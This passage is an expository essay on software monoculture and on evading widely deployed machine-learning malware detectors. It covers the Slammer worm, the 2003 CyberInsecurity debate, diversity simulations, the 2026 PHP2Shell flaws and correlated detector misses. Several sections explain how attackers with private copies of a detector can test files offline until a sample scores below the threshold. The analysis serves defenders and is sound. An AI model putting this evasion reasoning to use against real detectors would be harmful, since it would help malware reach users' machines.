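# Software monoculture and the evasion of widely deployed machine-learning detectors

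## Identical software and learned detectors: the background

A software monoculture is a population of computers most of which run the same program for the same job. A flaw in that program is a flaw in every computer that runs it, so an attacker who finds one working attack can use it many times. Millions of computers also run the same few antivirus products, many of which now decide what to block using a model trained on examples alongside rules written by people. What an attacker gains when every target runs the same defence depends on how software fails and how a detector decides what to block.

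### Flaws, exploits and shared software

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Programming mistakes, careless settings, and unexpected interactions between two sound programs can all create vulnerabilities. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to make software do something its owner does not want, such as a document that makes a word processor run the attacker's code.

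A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem in it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, note that only a patch or a newer version can completely remove a vulnerability while keeping all of the software's functions. But the patch may arrive days, weeks or months after the flaw becomes public, and publicity usually raises the risk in the meantime because more attackers start writing exploits. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders know about it, which is called a zero-day attack.

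Malware is malicious software. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, usually without user action. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one kind that spreads by exploiting a vulnerability in a network service, a program that answers requests from other computers. Shared software helps such a worm spread, because each infected machine can attack every other machine that runs the same unpatched service.

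*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) defines a monoculture as an environment in which most systems "run apparently identical software components for some or all services". Schneider and Ken Birman, both computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote it to report the results of a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers. The term comes from biology, where a single pathogen can wipe out a uniform crop but tends to leave survivors in a varied one.

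In that wording, "some or all services" means that an office with three operating systems and one email program is still a monoculture for email. "Apparently" covers copies that look the same to their users but differ underneath, for instance in where they keep their data in memory.

Organisations have good reasons to want uniformity. Identical machines are cheaper to administer, staff who change departments need less retraining, and the cost of training spreads over more users. But critics of uniformity were well known by the time of the workshop, especially Dan Geer and his co-authors, whose 2003 report warned about the dominance of Windows. Coffee (2006), in *There's More than One Monoculture*, thought they had identified the risk accurately but added that a dominant operating system may be the least dangerous kind of monoculture.

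Antivirus software can also create a monoculture. NIST calls it the most common technical control against malware and recommends it on every machine for which a satisfactory product exists. An organisation that follows this advice by using a single vendor's product on all its machines has a monoculture in its detector, even if the rest of its software is varied.

### How antivirus software decides

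A detector is software that labels files, messages or behaviour as harmful or harmless. Antivirus products combine several techniques, the oldest of which is the signature, a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware. The simplest signature is a fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents. Signatures match known threats, while hand-written rules of thumb (heuristics) and machine learning are meant to catch new malware, or old malware that has changed enough to get past its signature (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025, *EMBER2024*).

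A learned classifier classifies a file by its resemblance to files already known to be malicious or harmless. Its makers collect a large number of these known files, describe each one as a list of numbers called features, and let a training algorithm look for combinations of features that separate the two groups. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a well-known example of this approach, with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious, and 200,000 more for testing. Its features come from inspecting a file without running it. They include the file's size, the Windows functions it calls, the number of web addresses in its text, and how random its bytes look (compressed or encrypted material looks very random). Each file becomes 2,351 numbers, or 2,568 in the dataset's 2024 successor.

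Suppose an office worker receives a program called invoice_viewer.exe by email. The program is malware that its author finished yesterday.

The antivirus product first computes the file's fingerprint and looks it up. Nobody has catalogued this file, so the signature check finds nothing. The product then extracts the file's features: a length of 412,000 bytes, 41 imported Windows functions, three web addresses, a randomness of 7.4 out of 8, no digital signature from a publisher, and about 2,500 other numbers.

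Many malware classifiers then use decision trees to compute a score. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features and returns a number, which is positive if the pattern resembles malware and negative if it resembles harmless software. If a model has four trees that return +1.1, +0.9, −0.4 and +0.6, the sum is 2.2, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−2.2), converts it to a score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real models have more trees (Anderson and Roth used 100). The score behaves like a probability only if the files in the field resemble the training files and come in similar proportions.

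Last, the product compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.871, the product blocks a file that scores 0.90. Evasion means changing a harmful file so that its score drops below the threshold but the program still does its harm.

### Misses and false alarms

A second invented file is the installer for a small accounting firm's own software. It is harmless but compressed and unsigned, and it scores 0.88. With the threshold at 0.871, the product blocks both files, and blocking the installer is a false alarm. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, the installer runs, but so does the malware, which is a miss. A threshold of 0.89 would get both right. Across a million files, no threshold gets every file right, because the scores of harmful and harmless files overlap. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose which mistake to make more often.

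At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of harmless files and caught about 93% of malicious ones. When they allowed false alarms on up to 1% of harmless files, it caught more than 98%. Their test set held 100,000 files of each kind, so the model missed roughly 7,000 malicious files and raised fewer than 100 false alarms at the stricter setting. At the looser setting, it missed at most about 1,800 and raised up to 1,000 false alarms.

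The loose setting is a worse choice than it appears from those numbers, because nearly every file on an ordinary computer is harmless. On a machine with 20,000 harmless program files, a detector would raise about 200 false alarms at a rate of 1% and 20 at a rate of 0.1%, even if the machine had no malware. Joyce and colleagues observe that many detection tasks call for false-alarm rates below 0.1%. Misses are harmful too. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists the need for very few misses and few false alarms at once as a particular difficulty of security work, and adds that trying to meet both demands leaves models more open to attack.

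Commercial products face the same choice. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, writes in its *False Alarm Test* (2026) that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor that tolerates false alarms. The laboratory therefore tests for both missed malware and false alarms. In its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), which covered 20 products, a product with a high rate of false alarms lost part of its award. The false-alarm report also warns that a rule that misfires on a few rare files today may misfire on a very common one later. In a monoculture, that false alarm, like a miss, occurs on every machine that has the rule.

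Anderson and Roth's results probably overstate how well learned detectors catch new malware. They labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had already flagged it, and they described the dataset as relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues required agreement among only five unrelated products, covered six file formats, and tested on files that first appeared up to twelve weeks after the training period. Their model caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

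Learning from examples helps a detector catch some malware that signatures miss, but this ability is limited. The model did much worse on 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had flagged at first. Given one malicious and one harmless file chosen at random, it scored the malicious file higher 99.7% of the time in the ordinary test but 95.4% of the time with the hard files, so it put about fifteen times as many pairs in the wrong order. Even that understates the problem, because harmless files outnumber the hard files almost fifty to one in the test, and a low false-alarm rate can still produce more false alarms than true detections. The model was also less accurate on malware families absent from its training data, though it handled new versions of familiar families well.

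### Where the detector runs

A detector can run on the user's machine, on its maker's servers, or partly on each. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes how the antivirus software that comes with Windows uses both. Small models run on the user's computer. When one of them flags a file as suspicious, the software sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, where about 30 larger models, most of them updated daily, examine it along with Microsoft's data on files seen elsewhere. The service responds in a fraction of a second.

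The outbreak in the title began on February 3, 2018, when a campaign to spread Emotet, a family of malware that steals banking details, tried to reach over a thousand victims in half an hour. Microsoft reported that a client model of 20 decision trees detected the file, that at least nine of the cloud models also flagged it, and that the product protected all of those users.

Some files fall in between. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how a user in St. Petersburg downloaded new ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for money, disguised as a Flash update. Several cloud models scored it as suspicious, but not with a high enough probability to block it, so the service had the client hold the file and upload all of it for closer study. A product can therefore have more than one threshold, and delay its verdict on files that score between them while it gathers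 more evidence.

According to Microsoft's current documentation, the client still decides first and turns to the cloud for threats it does not recognise. Microsoft cautions that a customer who switches off cloud protection is left with the local models and similar functions.

Microsoft runs detection models on both the client and its cloud servers, partly for speed and computing power. In 2018 it gave another reason, which bears directly on monoculture. Attackers can copy the client and test its models all day without Microsoft's knowledge, but to test the cloud models they have to contact Microsoft's servers, and the company can then react.

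### What the attacker may have

An attacker may have the full model, a working copy of the product, or only the detector's outputs for files sent to it.

An attacker who has the full model can read its features, trees and threshold, and can calculate how any change to a file would alter the file's score. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. That is a strong assumption, and NIST values it mainly for testing defences against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. NIST calls everything between the two gray-box, for example when an attacker knows which features a detector uses but not their weights.

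An attacker who sees only a detector's answers learns more from a score such as 0.90, which shows how close a file is to the threshold, than from the word "blocked". Attacks exist for both cases, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure is for classifiers in general, not antivirus products. The maker of a cloud detector can in principle see all of those queries, but noticing them is harder, because a thousand queries from a patient attacker would be a very small part of the traffic. Microsoft's service was already receiving billions of queries a day in 2018.

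Attackers who have a working copy of a detector are hard to place in NIST's scheme, which classifies attackers by what they know, not by who can watch them. Someone who installs an antivirus product on a spare computer may know nothing about the model inside it, and so counts as a black-box attacker. But they can test as many files as they like offline, where no one can watch, and can also take the program apart to learn how it works, which moves them towards the white-box case. Such offline study preceded the 2019 bypass of Cylance's AI-based antivirus.

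An attacker's private copy of a detector is more useful when all the targets run the same detector. If every target had a different one, passing on the attacker's machine would at best suggest that a file might pass elsewhere. When the targets run the same version with the same settings as the attacker, and no cloud service also checks the file, each local detector computes the same score and compares it with the same threshold, so the attacker knows the result before sending anything.

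## The argument against software monoculture and the replies to it

In *CyberInsecurity*, published in September 2003, seven security specialists argued that the dominance of one operating system, Microsoft Windows, had become a danger to whole societies (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They were not the first to worry about monoculture, but much of the later debate was a response to their report. The main questions in that debate are whether one attack can reach every copy of a program and whether the drawbacks of variety outweigh its benefits.

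### The 2003 report

Geer and colleagues cite a market count that put Windows at 94% of the software of its kind sold to American consumers in 2002. Their argument against this runs in five steps:

1. Nearly all networked computers run the same software, so a flaw in one of them is a flaw in nearly all of them.
2. An attacker who can exploit the flaw on one machine can therefore exploit it on the others, with little guesswork about each target.
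3. Every captured machine can attack more machines, so the failure spreads without further effort from the attacker. The report's term for this is cascade failure.
4. Spare machines give no protection, because they have the same flaw.
5. The remaining protection is to run several kinds of machine, so that no single attack reaches all of them.

The fourth step goes against ordinary engineering practice, which handles breakdowns by keeping spares. Suppose a firm has two identical servers, each with a 1% chance of a hardware fault on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that both servers fail on the same day is 0.01%, so the second server makes a total outage much less likely. But it doesn't protect against an exploit, because an exploit that takes over the first server also takes over the second.

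The seven therefore recommended that no operating system make up more than half of the installed machines in a government or a critical industry, and that Microsoft be required to publish its interfaces and offer its Office programs on rival systems. They saw little use in splitting the company in two, because that would replace one monopoly with two.

They also claimed, separately, that Windows had unusually many flaws. They had no count of flaws, so they assumed that the number grows with the square of the amount of code. Using estimates that Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code as its competitors', they estimated that those systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The monoculture argument does not depend on that figure, because it applies to any dominant program with at least one serious flaw.

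The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, published the report. In its introduction, the association wrote that it and the seven had reached their conclusions independently. Geer was then chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy whose clients included Microsoft, and @stake dismissed him when the report came out. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer (2005) joked that his employer had given the publicity a rocket booster. He also wrote that the group had invented nothing. He thought that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in this sense, in a 1997 workshop paper with Anil Somayaji and David Ackley, *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, which proposed randomly changing copies of a program so that they differ.

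The report got attention but changed little. Ten days after it appeared, members of the US House of Representatives questioned the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture. The department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software.

### Cascades and the Slammer worm

Geer restated the third step in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a magazine exchange with Dave Aucsmith, a security specialist at Microsoft. He compares a captured computer to a person who goes from infected to infectious. Spread is easiest when all machines are identical, because the attacking program doesn't have to make any decisions about its targets and only has to find machines it has not attacked yet.

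The Slammer worm had shown how fast an attack can spread among machines that share a flaw. It began to spread on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. At the initial rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down.

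No administrator can respond in two minutes, or even ten, but Geer and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw had been available for six months. They say patches go uninstalled because some users do not know how to install them, and operators of critical systems dare not do so before testing them. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days in 2003, so unpatched flaws piled up.

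Slammer supports the first three steps of the argument, but for a smaller population than the report described. The worm could infect only computers running one database program, and most Windows computers did not run it. A cascade can infect nearly all the machines vulnerable to it in minutes and still miss most of the machines on the Internet.

### Geer's calculation

In the 2005 column, Geer tried to work out how much risk an organisation could tolerate on each machine. Let x be the probability that a given machine becomes infected from outside during some period, and let y be the number of machines. One machine escapes with probability 1 − x. If the infections are independent, all of the machines escape with probability (1 − x)^y, and the chance that at least one becomes infected is

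1 − (1 − x)^y.

Geer looked for the value of x that makes this chance 50%, which is x = 1 − 0.5^(1/y). For 5,000 machines, x is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000 machines, it is about 1 in 144,000. An organisation can therefore face a 50% risk even when the risk looks negligible to each employee.

He then worked out how many dangerous websites this corresponded to. The web had about 25 million sites at the time. If 3,400 of them could infect a visitor, and each of an organisation's 5,000 employees visited one site at random, the organisation would have a better than even chance of an infection. With 100,000 employees, about 175 such sites would be enough.

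The formula gives the chance of at least one infection in any collection of machines, identical or not, so it does not yet depend on monoculture. Geer's conclusion about an attack "taking down the enterprise" also relies on his stated assumption that an infection, once inside, spreads among the machines there. If each of 5,000 machines has a 1 in 7,200 risk of infection, the average number infected is 0.7 without spread and 2,500 with it, because there is then an even chance of losing all 5,000.

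This assumption holds in a monoculture because an infection that gets into one machine can get into others with the same flaw in the same way. In the table below, the organisation divides its 5,000 machines equally among one, two or ten operating systems. Each machine still has a risk of 1 in 7,200, and an infection spreads to every machine with the same operating system and to no others.

| Operating systems | Chance of any infection | Chance of losing every machine | Average number of machines lost |
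|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.6% | about 1,460 |
| 10 | 50% | practically zero | about 335 |

Variety leaves the organisation as likely as before to have an intruder somewhere (the first column of results), but much less likely to lose everything. The figures also depend on two favourable conditions. The systems have to fail independently, which different programs often do not, and the infection has to stay within the system where it started.

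Geer's own data suggest that full spread was far from normal, even among Windows machines. Geer estimates that about 15% of all desktop computers were captured, based on 30,000 new captures a day, 100 days until repair and 200 million computers. Those inputs give 3 million captured computers, or 1.5%, so Geer's estimate seems to be ten times too high. But even 1.5% is about a hundred times the risk per computer at which a firm with 5,000 computers has an even chance of at least one infection. If one infected computer usually brought down the rest, hardly any large firm would have been working in 2005. Office computers were probably safer than the average home computer, and many infections could not spread by themselves. Still, the calculation for the firm is best read as a worst case.

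### How alike identical machines are

Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, later became more sceptical of it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still accepts that a shared flaw exposes everyone to the same exploit, but he names three problems with the analysis. One is that an exploit won't necessarily succeed against every computer with the flaw. Two computers with the same operating system may have different patches, settings, firewalls and antivirus programs, and they are on different networks. His example is the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%.

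Storm is an imperfect example. It spread mainly through emails that tricked people into running it, so many of the billion never received it or did not fall for it, and their computers may have been as vulnerable as any. The general point is still sound. Slammer could infect nearly all vulnerable machines because it needed only a reachable, unpatched copy of the database software on each. An attack that has several requirements loses some machines at each one.

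Aucsmith had made a similar reply in the exchange with Geer. Living things share much of their basic biochemistry but differ in other ways, and he thought computers were similar because they have standard interfaces for efficiency but varied defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls.

Both men relied on the variety of surrounding defences to defend uniform operating systems. That reply is weaker when the defences are uniform too. If every machine in an organisation has the same antivirus product with the same settings, there are no differences in antivirus that might stop an attack that succeeded on one machine from succeeding on another.

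### The price of variety

Other critics accept that variety limits the damage but deny that it is worth having. Aucsmith's main objection in the 2003 exchange is cost. An organisation with several systems gives up the savings of uniformity, and if it has written its own applications, it must rewrite them for each one. He observes that airlines standardise their aircraft and accept the risk that a design defect will ground the whole fleet, rather than flying as many types as possible. An airline can at least estimate that risk from long records of defects and groundings. In 2003 nobody had comparable figures for worms, so Aucsmith's cost-benefit analysis weighed a well-known cost against a guess at the risk.

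Schneier adds that expertise also costs money. Running two operating systems would cost less than twice as much as running one, because some of the knowledge carries over, but the staff would know each system less well. He considers a single system locked down by experts far safer than two systems run by less expert administrators.

Another reply is that buyers have few operating systems to choose from. Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news?*, called the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant". If an organisation bought operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, a new exploit would threaten only about 10% of its machines. But Bradner could not think of more than three realistic choices for a personal computer. He also expected that any alternative would attract more attackers as it became more popular.

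Schneier makes the same complaint by comparing software to potatoes. The Irish crop that failed in the 1840s was of one variety, while South American farmers grew hundreds. An organisation that goes from one operating system to two still has far less variety than those farmers had, so Schneier writes that "two is little better than one". That is too strong if the aim is to keep some computers working after an attack. As the table above shows, a second system reduces the chance of total loss from 50% to 8.6%, provided that the systems fail independently. Geer cites a study by Sean Gorman and colleagues in which the effects of an attack became sharply worse once a single platform reached 43% of the communicating machines. By that measure, two systems with equal shares would both be too common, as would a system at the 50% limit that Geer and the others had proposed two years earlier.

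Finally, Schneier argues that variety can make a network less secure, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component. With two systems, an attacker can choose the weaker one. An attacker who wants to disable every computer still has to beat both systems, but a spy may need only one computer, and each additional system gives the spy another chance.

### Configuration, technology and trust attacks

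In their report on the 2007 workshop about the US Air Force's uniform desktop computers, Ken Birman and Schneider concluded that the effect of a monoculture depends on the kind of attack. They divided attacks into three kinds, according to who introduces the weakness.

Configuration attacks exploit weaknesses that an administrator or user introduced when setting up or adding software, such as by leaving an unneeded service open. A monoculture helps against these attacks because experts can carefully work out one configuration and apply it everywhere. In a mixed network, "every machine is a world unto itself" and some machine will almost certainly have bad settings.

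Technology attacks exploit programming or design errors made by the software's maker. Slammer was one, as were nearly all the attacks in the 2003 report. A monoculture makes these attacks worse because every machine has the same error.

Trust attacks exploit the fact that computers inside an organisation's network usually accept requests from one another that they would refuse from outside machines. An attacker who controls one computer can therefore often take control of others without exploiting the same flaw again. Variety makes these attacks easier, because an attacker facing ten kinds of machine needs a way into only one. The table of 5,000 machines assumes that infections stay within one operating system. A trust attack removes that condition, so the results for two and ten systems become as bad as the result for one.

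Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and then vary it artificially. The version of Windows it was about to adopt already placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, so an exploit written for one copy would often fail on another. They wanted application makers to do something similar and, in the longer run, the Air Force to redesign its networks so that machines trusted each other less. Artificial variation avoids several of the drawbacks that Aucsmith and Schneier describe, because administrators still manage one product even though attackers face many slightly different copies of it.

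The participants acknowledged most of the gaps in their case. The advice to standardise depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind. The participants believed they were, but had no data and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. They also expected that closing off configuration attacks would push attackers towards technology attacks, so the monoculture would become more dangerous as it succeeded in stopping the first kind. Artificial variety works only with some probability, and when it works, the attacked program usually crashes. A crash is better than a takeover for most offices, but the Air Force may need the program to keep running.

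They found one kind of monoculture that random changes inside a program do not protect against. A successful standard, such as JavaScript for web pages, makes different products behave alike, including in ways that turn out to be unsafe. Random changes do not help if the attack uses behaviour that every version is supposed to have. Schneier accepts this as a condition of being on the Internet, since computers that are too different from each other cannot communicate.

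### A simulated network

These arguments are mostly qualitative, and nobody can run an organisation twice to compare the results. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation instead. The simulated network had 2,003 computers, made up of ten groups of 200 desktop machines, a web server, an email server and a database server. Each desktop machine ran a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. Every piece of software had some probability of containing a flaw. An attacker broke in from outside, tried to gain full control of each captured machine, and moved on to others. The researchers averaged each result over 100 runs and measured damage as the share of applications, or of operating systems, that the attacker ended up controlling.

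One comparison replaced the single version of each program with ten independently written versions and kept the probability of a flaw the same. Against an attacker with an exploit for every flaw, this made almost no difference to the average damage. But with ten versions the damage rose gradually as the attacker acquired more exploits, whereas with a single version one new exploit could suddenly give the attacker a large part of the network.

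If a program has a 20% chance of being flawed, an organisation that runs one version of it has a 20% chance of having all its machines exposed. An organisation that spreads its machines evenly across ten versions will typically have about two flawed ones, which expose about a fifth of its machines. The average exposure is the same in both cases, but an organisation that could survive losing a fifth of its machines and not all of them should prefer the ten versions.

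When the versions differed in quality, quality mattered more than diversity. Ten versions with a 20% chance of a flaw led to 1.5 times as much damage as one version with a 10% chance. Diversity also increased the damage among products that already compete on the market. When half of the computers switched to an operating system with twice the flaw rate, the share of captured applications rose from 37% to 45%. Chen and colleagues note that writing several versions costs more, so poor versions are a realistic danger, which extends Schneier's point about expertise to the people who write software.

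They also report that diversity at every level, from applications to the operating system, reduced damage by 39% compared with a monoculture. That figure overstates the benefit of diversity, because the diverse versions had a 10% chance of a flaw and the monoculture had a 20% chance. The attacker again had every exploit, and diversity without better quality had barely changed the average damage from such an attacker, so most of the 39% probably comes from the lower flaw rate.

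Diversity did reduce average damage when the attacker's resources were limited. In another experiment, the attacker had only two exploits for each program, and one version in five was flawed. Using up to ten versions brought no significant gain, because at most two were flawed and the attacker could exploit both. Beyond ten, there were more flawed versions than the attacker had exploits for, so average damage fell, though each further version helped less. With 100 versions, 20 were flawed and the attacker could exploit only two of them. This fits Schneier's remark that two systems are little better than one, at least against an attacker who has two exploits.

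The table of 5,000 machines made small amounts of variety look more useful because it assumed that each infection arrived by chance and worked on only one system. An attacker who has bought or written an exploit for every system does not depend on chance. Variety mainly increases the number of exploits that attacker needs. With ten versions of each operating system instead of one, the simulated attacker needed almost ten times as many exploits to reach the same result.

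All these numbers depend on inputs the researchers chose, since they had no real data to fit. The simulated defenders also could not patch or disconnect machines during an attack. The simulation is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting how much a real organisation would gain.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent security emergency came close to a natural test of the 2003 argument. About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026). On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers released urgent patches for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected, which covers more than a decade of releases.

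According to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), someone reported the memory problem underlying the flaws in 2020, and a security audit found it again in 2024. It stayed unfixed because no one had shown that an attacker could use it. Calif, a security research company, began an AI-assisted audit of PHP at the end of July 2026 at OpenAI's invitation, and within days it had the first pieces of a working attack. Calif shares credit for the discovery with OpenAI and the security company Wiz.

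The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before the public, but word got out. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of reports, quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the release. OffSeq recorded the first suspicious request to its decoys about 16 hours before the patch. Some websites went into maintenance mode as a precaution. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attack attempts multiplied soon after the patches came out and that many servers were still running outdated versions.

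The first step of the 2003 argument therefore held almost perfectly, because a huge population shared the same flaws and attackers knew about them. The mass compromise predicted in its later steps did not follow. OffSeq saw only nine source addresses in its first 48 hours. Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by October 29. Wiz, whose findings Tsai also quotes, had seen few attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against any given target. Some of its partners, however, had private exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

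One reason is that the servers were less alike than their shared language suggests. According to Greig, dozens of experts said that most attackers would have to adapt the exploit to each kind of target. Tsai relays computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the attack relies on conditions that hold on a quiet test server, whereas on a busy site other visitors' requests keep disrupting them. This supports Schneier's objection that machines with the same software still differ, and is better evidence for it than the Storm worm.

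Central control also helped. A few large hosts run a great many websites, so patching those hosts early protected much of the web before most attackers had the details. Whittaker gives this coordination much of the credit, along with luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Birman and Schneider saw the same advantage in uniformity, which lets a few experts fix many machines at once. The servers that stayed vulnerable were mostly scattered ones whose owners had to find out about the problem themselves.

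The largest successful campaign on record attacked a much more uniform group of machines. On October 25 the security company Dream found traces of an operation, which it attributes to a Chinese group, against one vendor's firewalls, devices that filter an organisation's network traffic. The model attacked ran PHP. Dream told Greig that the attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls on the Internet, reduced it to 240 by country and software version, and took over 24 of them, most within two days. (The company's own report, *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), gives the total as 25 servers.) The attacker had written a version of the exploit for this product, with separate settings for different software releases, and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control.

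These totals are minimums, because successful intruders try not to be seen. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only left a backdoor. Geer had warned in the 2003 exchange that professionals would wait quietly for their moment while amateurs made the noise. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new PHP flaw that reopens the same attack route. By December 3, some in the field were wondering whether they had overreacted, a question that *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) takes up.

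Small differences between servers protect them only while adapting an exploit to each kind takes a lot of work. Dream found AI coding and hacking tools on the attacker's systems, although it is unclear how much of the work they did. If such tools make adaptation easy, websites will lose some of the protection they had in October. The firewalls had less of this protection to begin with, because one adapted exploit could work on every device running the same release. An antivirus product whose customers all receive the same build is more like those firewalls than the websites.

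## When different programs fail together

An organisation that does not want all its machines to depend on one program can buy a second from another company. In the example of the 5,000 machines, this greatly reduces the chance of losing all of them, but only if the two programs fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Programs from different companies often don't meet that condition.

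Engineers faced this problem before security specialists did, because they wanted to protect aircraft and railways from programming mistakes. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

This method would be very powerful if the programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would then fail together on one input in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000. For one in a million, it would take about 4.6 million. Testing each program separately and multiplying the failure rates takes far fewer tests. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental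 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this shortcut for extremely reliable software.

### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even when the teams that wrote them never communicated. They imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program, and define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the proportion of these programmers whose programs fail on it.

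Suppose two programs, picked at random from this population, receive the same input. Each fails with probability θ. The teams had no contact, so both fail with probability θ × θ, and for that one input the failures are independent. But inputs vary in difficulty. If the first program fails, the input is probably one of the harder ones, which makes the second program more likely than usual to fail as well. Over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

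P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this result to programs made by two different methods, A and B. Each input now has two difficulties, one for each method, and

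P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If the two methods are the same, the covariance is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

### Two detectors with the same hard files

Suppose two companies sell malware detectors, and a tenth of all harmful files are hard for both to detect. Each detector misses 55% of the hard files and 5% of the rest.

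| Harmful files | Share of all harmful files | Missed by each detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| Other | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each detector misses 10% of harmful files overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of the same files. The covariance adds 2.25 percentage points, which brings the joint miss rate to 3.25%. An organisation that blocks a file when either detector flags it therefore cuts its misses to about a third of what one detector alone would miss, rather than a tenth. The second detector misses 32.5% of the harmful files that got past the first, compared with 10% of all harmful files.

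The 3.25% is an average over many possible pairs of detectors. For two particular products with these miss rates, the share of files that both miss could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, depending on which files each one misses. To find out the actual share, a buyer has to test both products on the same files.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar measurement for AI systems that write and check software. It is the ratio of the observed rate of joint failure to the rate expected if failures were independent. In this example, the ratio is 3.25. Ghanem proposes measuring this because two companies that are legally and financially separate can still license the same AI model, with the same blind spots.

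Different malware detectors can also miss the same files because of their training data. Labels like Anderson and Roth's depend on the verdicts of existing antivirus products, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn about the files those products miss. Two companies that train on similar collections may therefore sell detectors that miss similar files.

### Why an attacker does better than the average

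Even 3.25% is too low when an attacker is trying to get past both detectors, because it assumes that harmful files arrive in their usual proportions, nine ordinary files for every hard one. An attacker can send only hard files, and 30.25% of those get past both detectors. If the attacker prepares ten different hard files and the results for them are independent, the chance that at least one gets past both is about 97%.

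An attacker who has private copies of both products can also test the files first and send only one that passes both. The 30.25% then affects only how many files the attacker has to try.

A majority vote can miss more hard files than a single detector does. Eckhardt and Lee show that when more than half of the programs in the population fail on an input, a vote among more programs is more likely to give the wrong answer. In the example, a single detector misses 55% of hard files and a majority vote of three misses about 57%. The figure approaches 100% as more voters are added. Over all harmful files, though, the vote of three reduces misses from 10% to 6.4%, so a test on ordinary malware would show an improvement even though an attacker with hard files would succeed slightly more often.

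### The experiment with 27 programs

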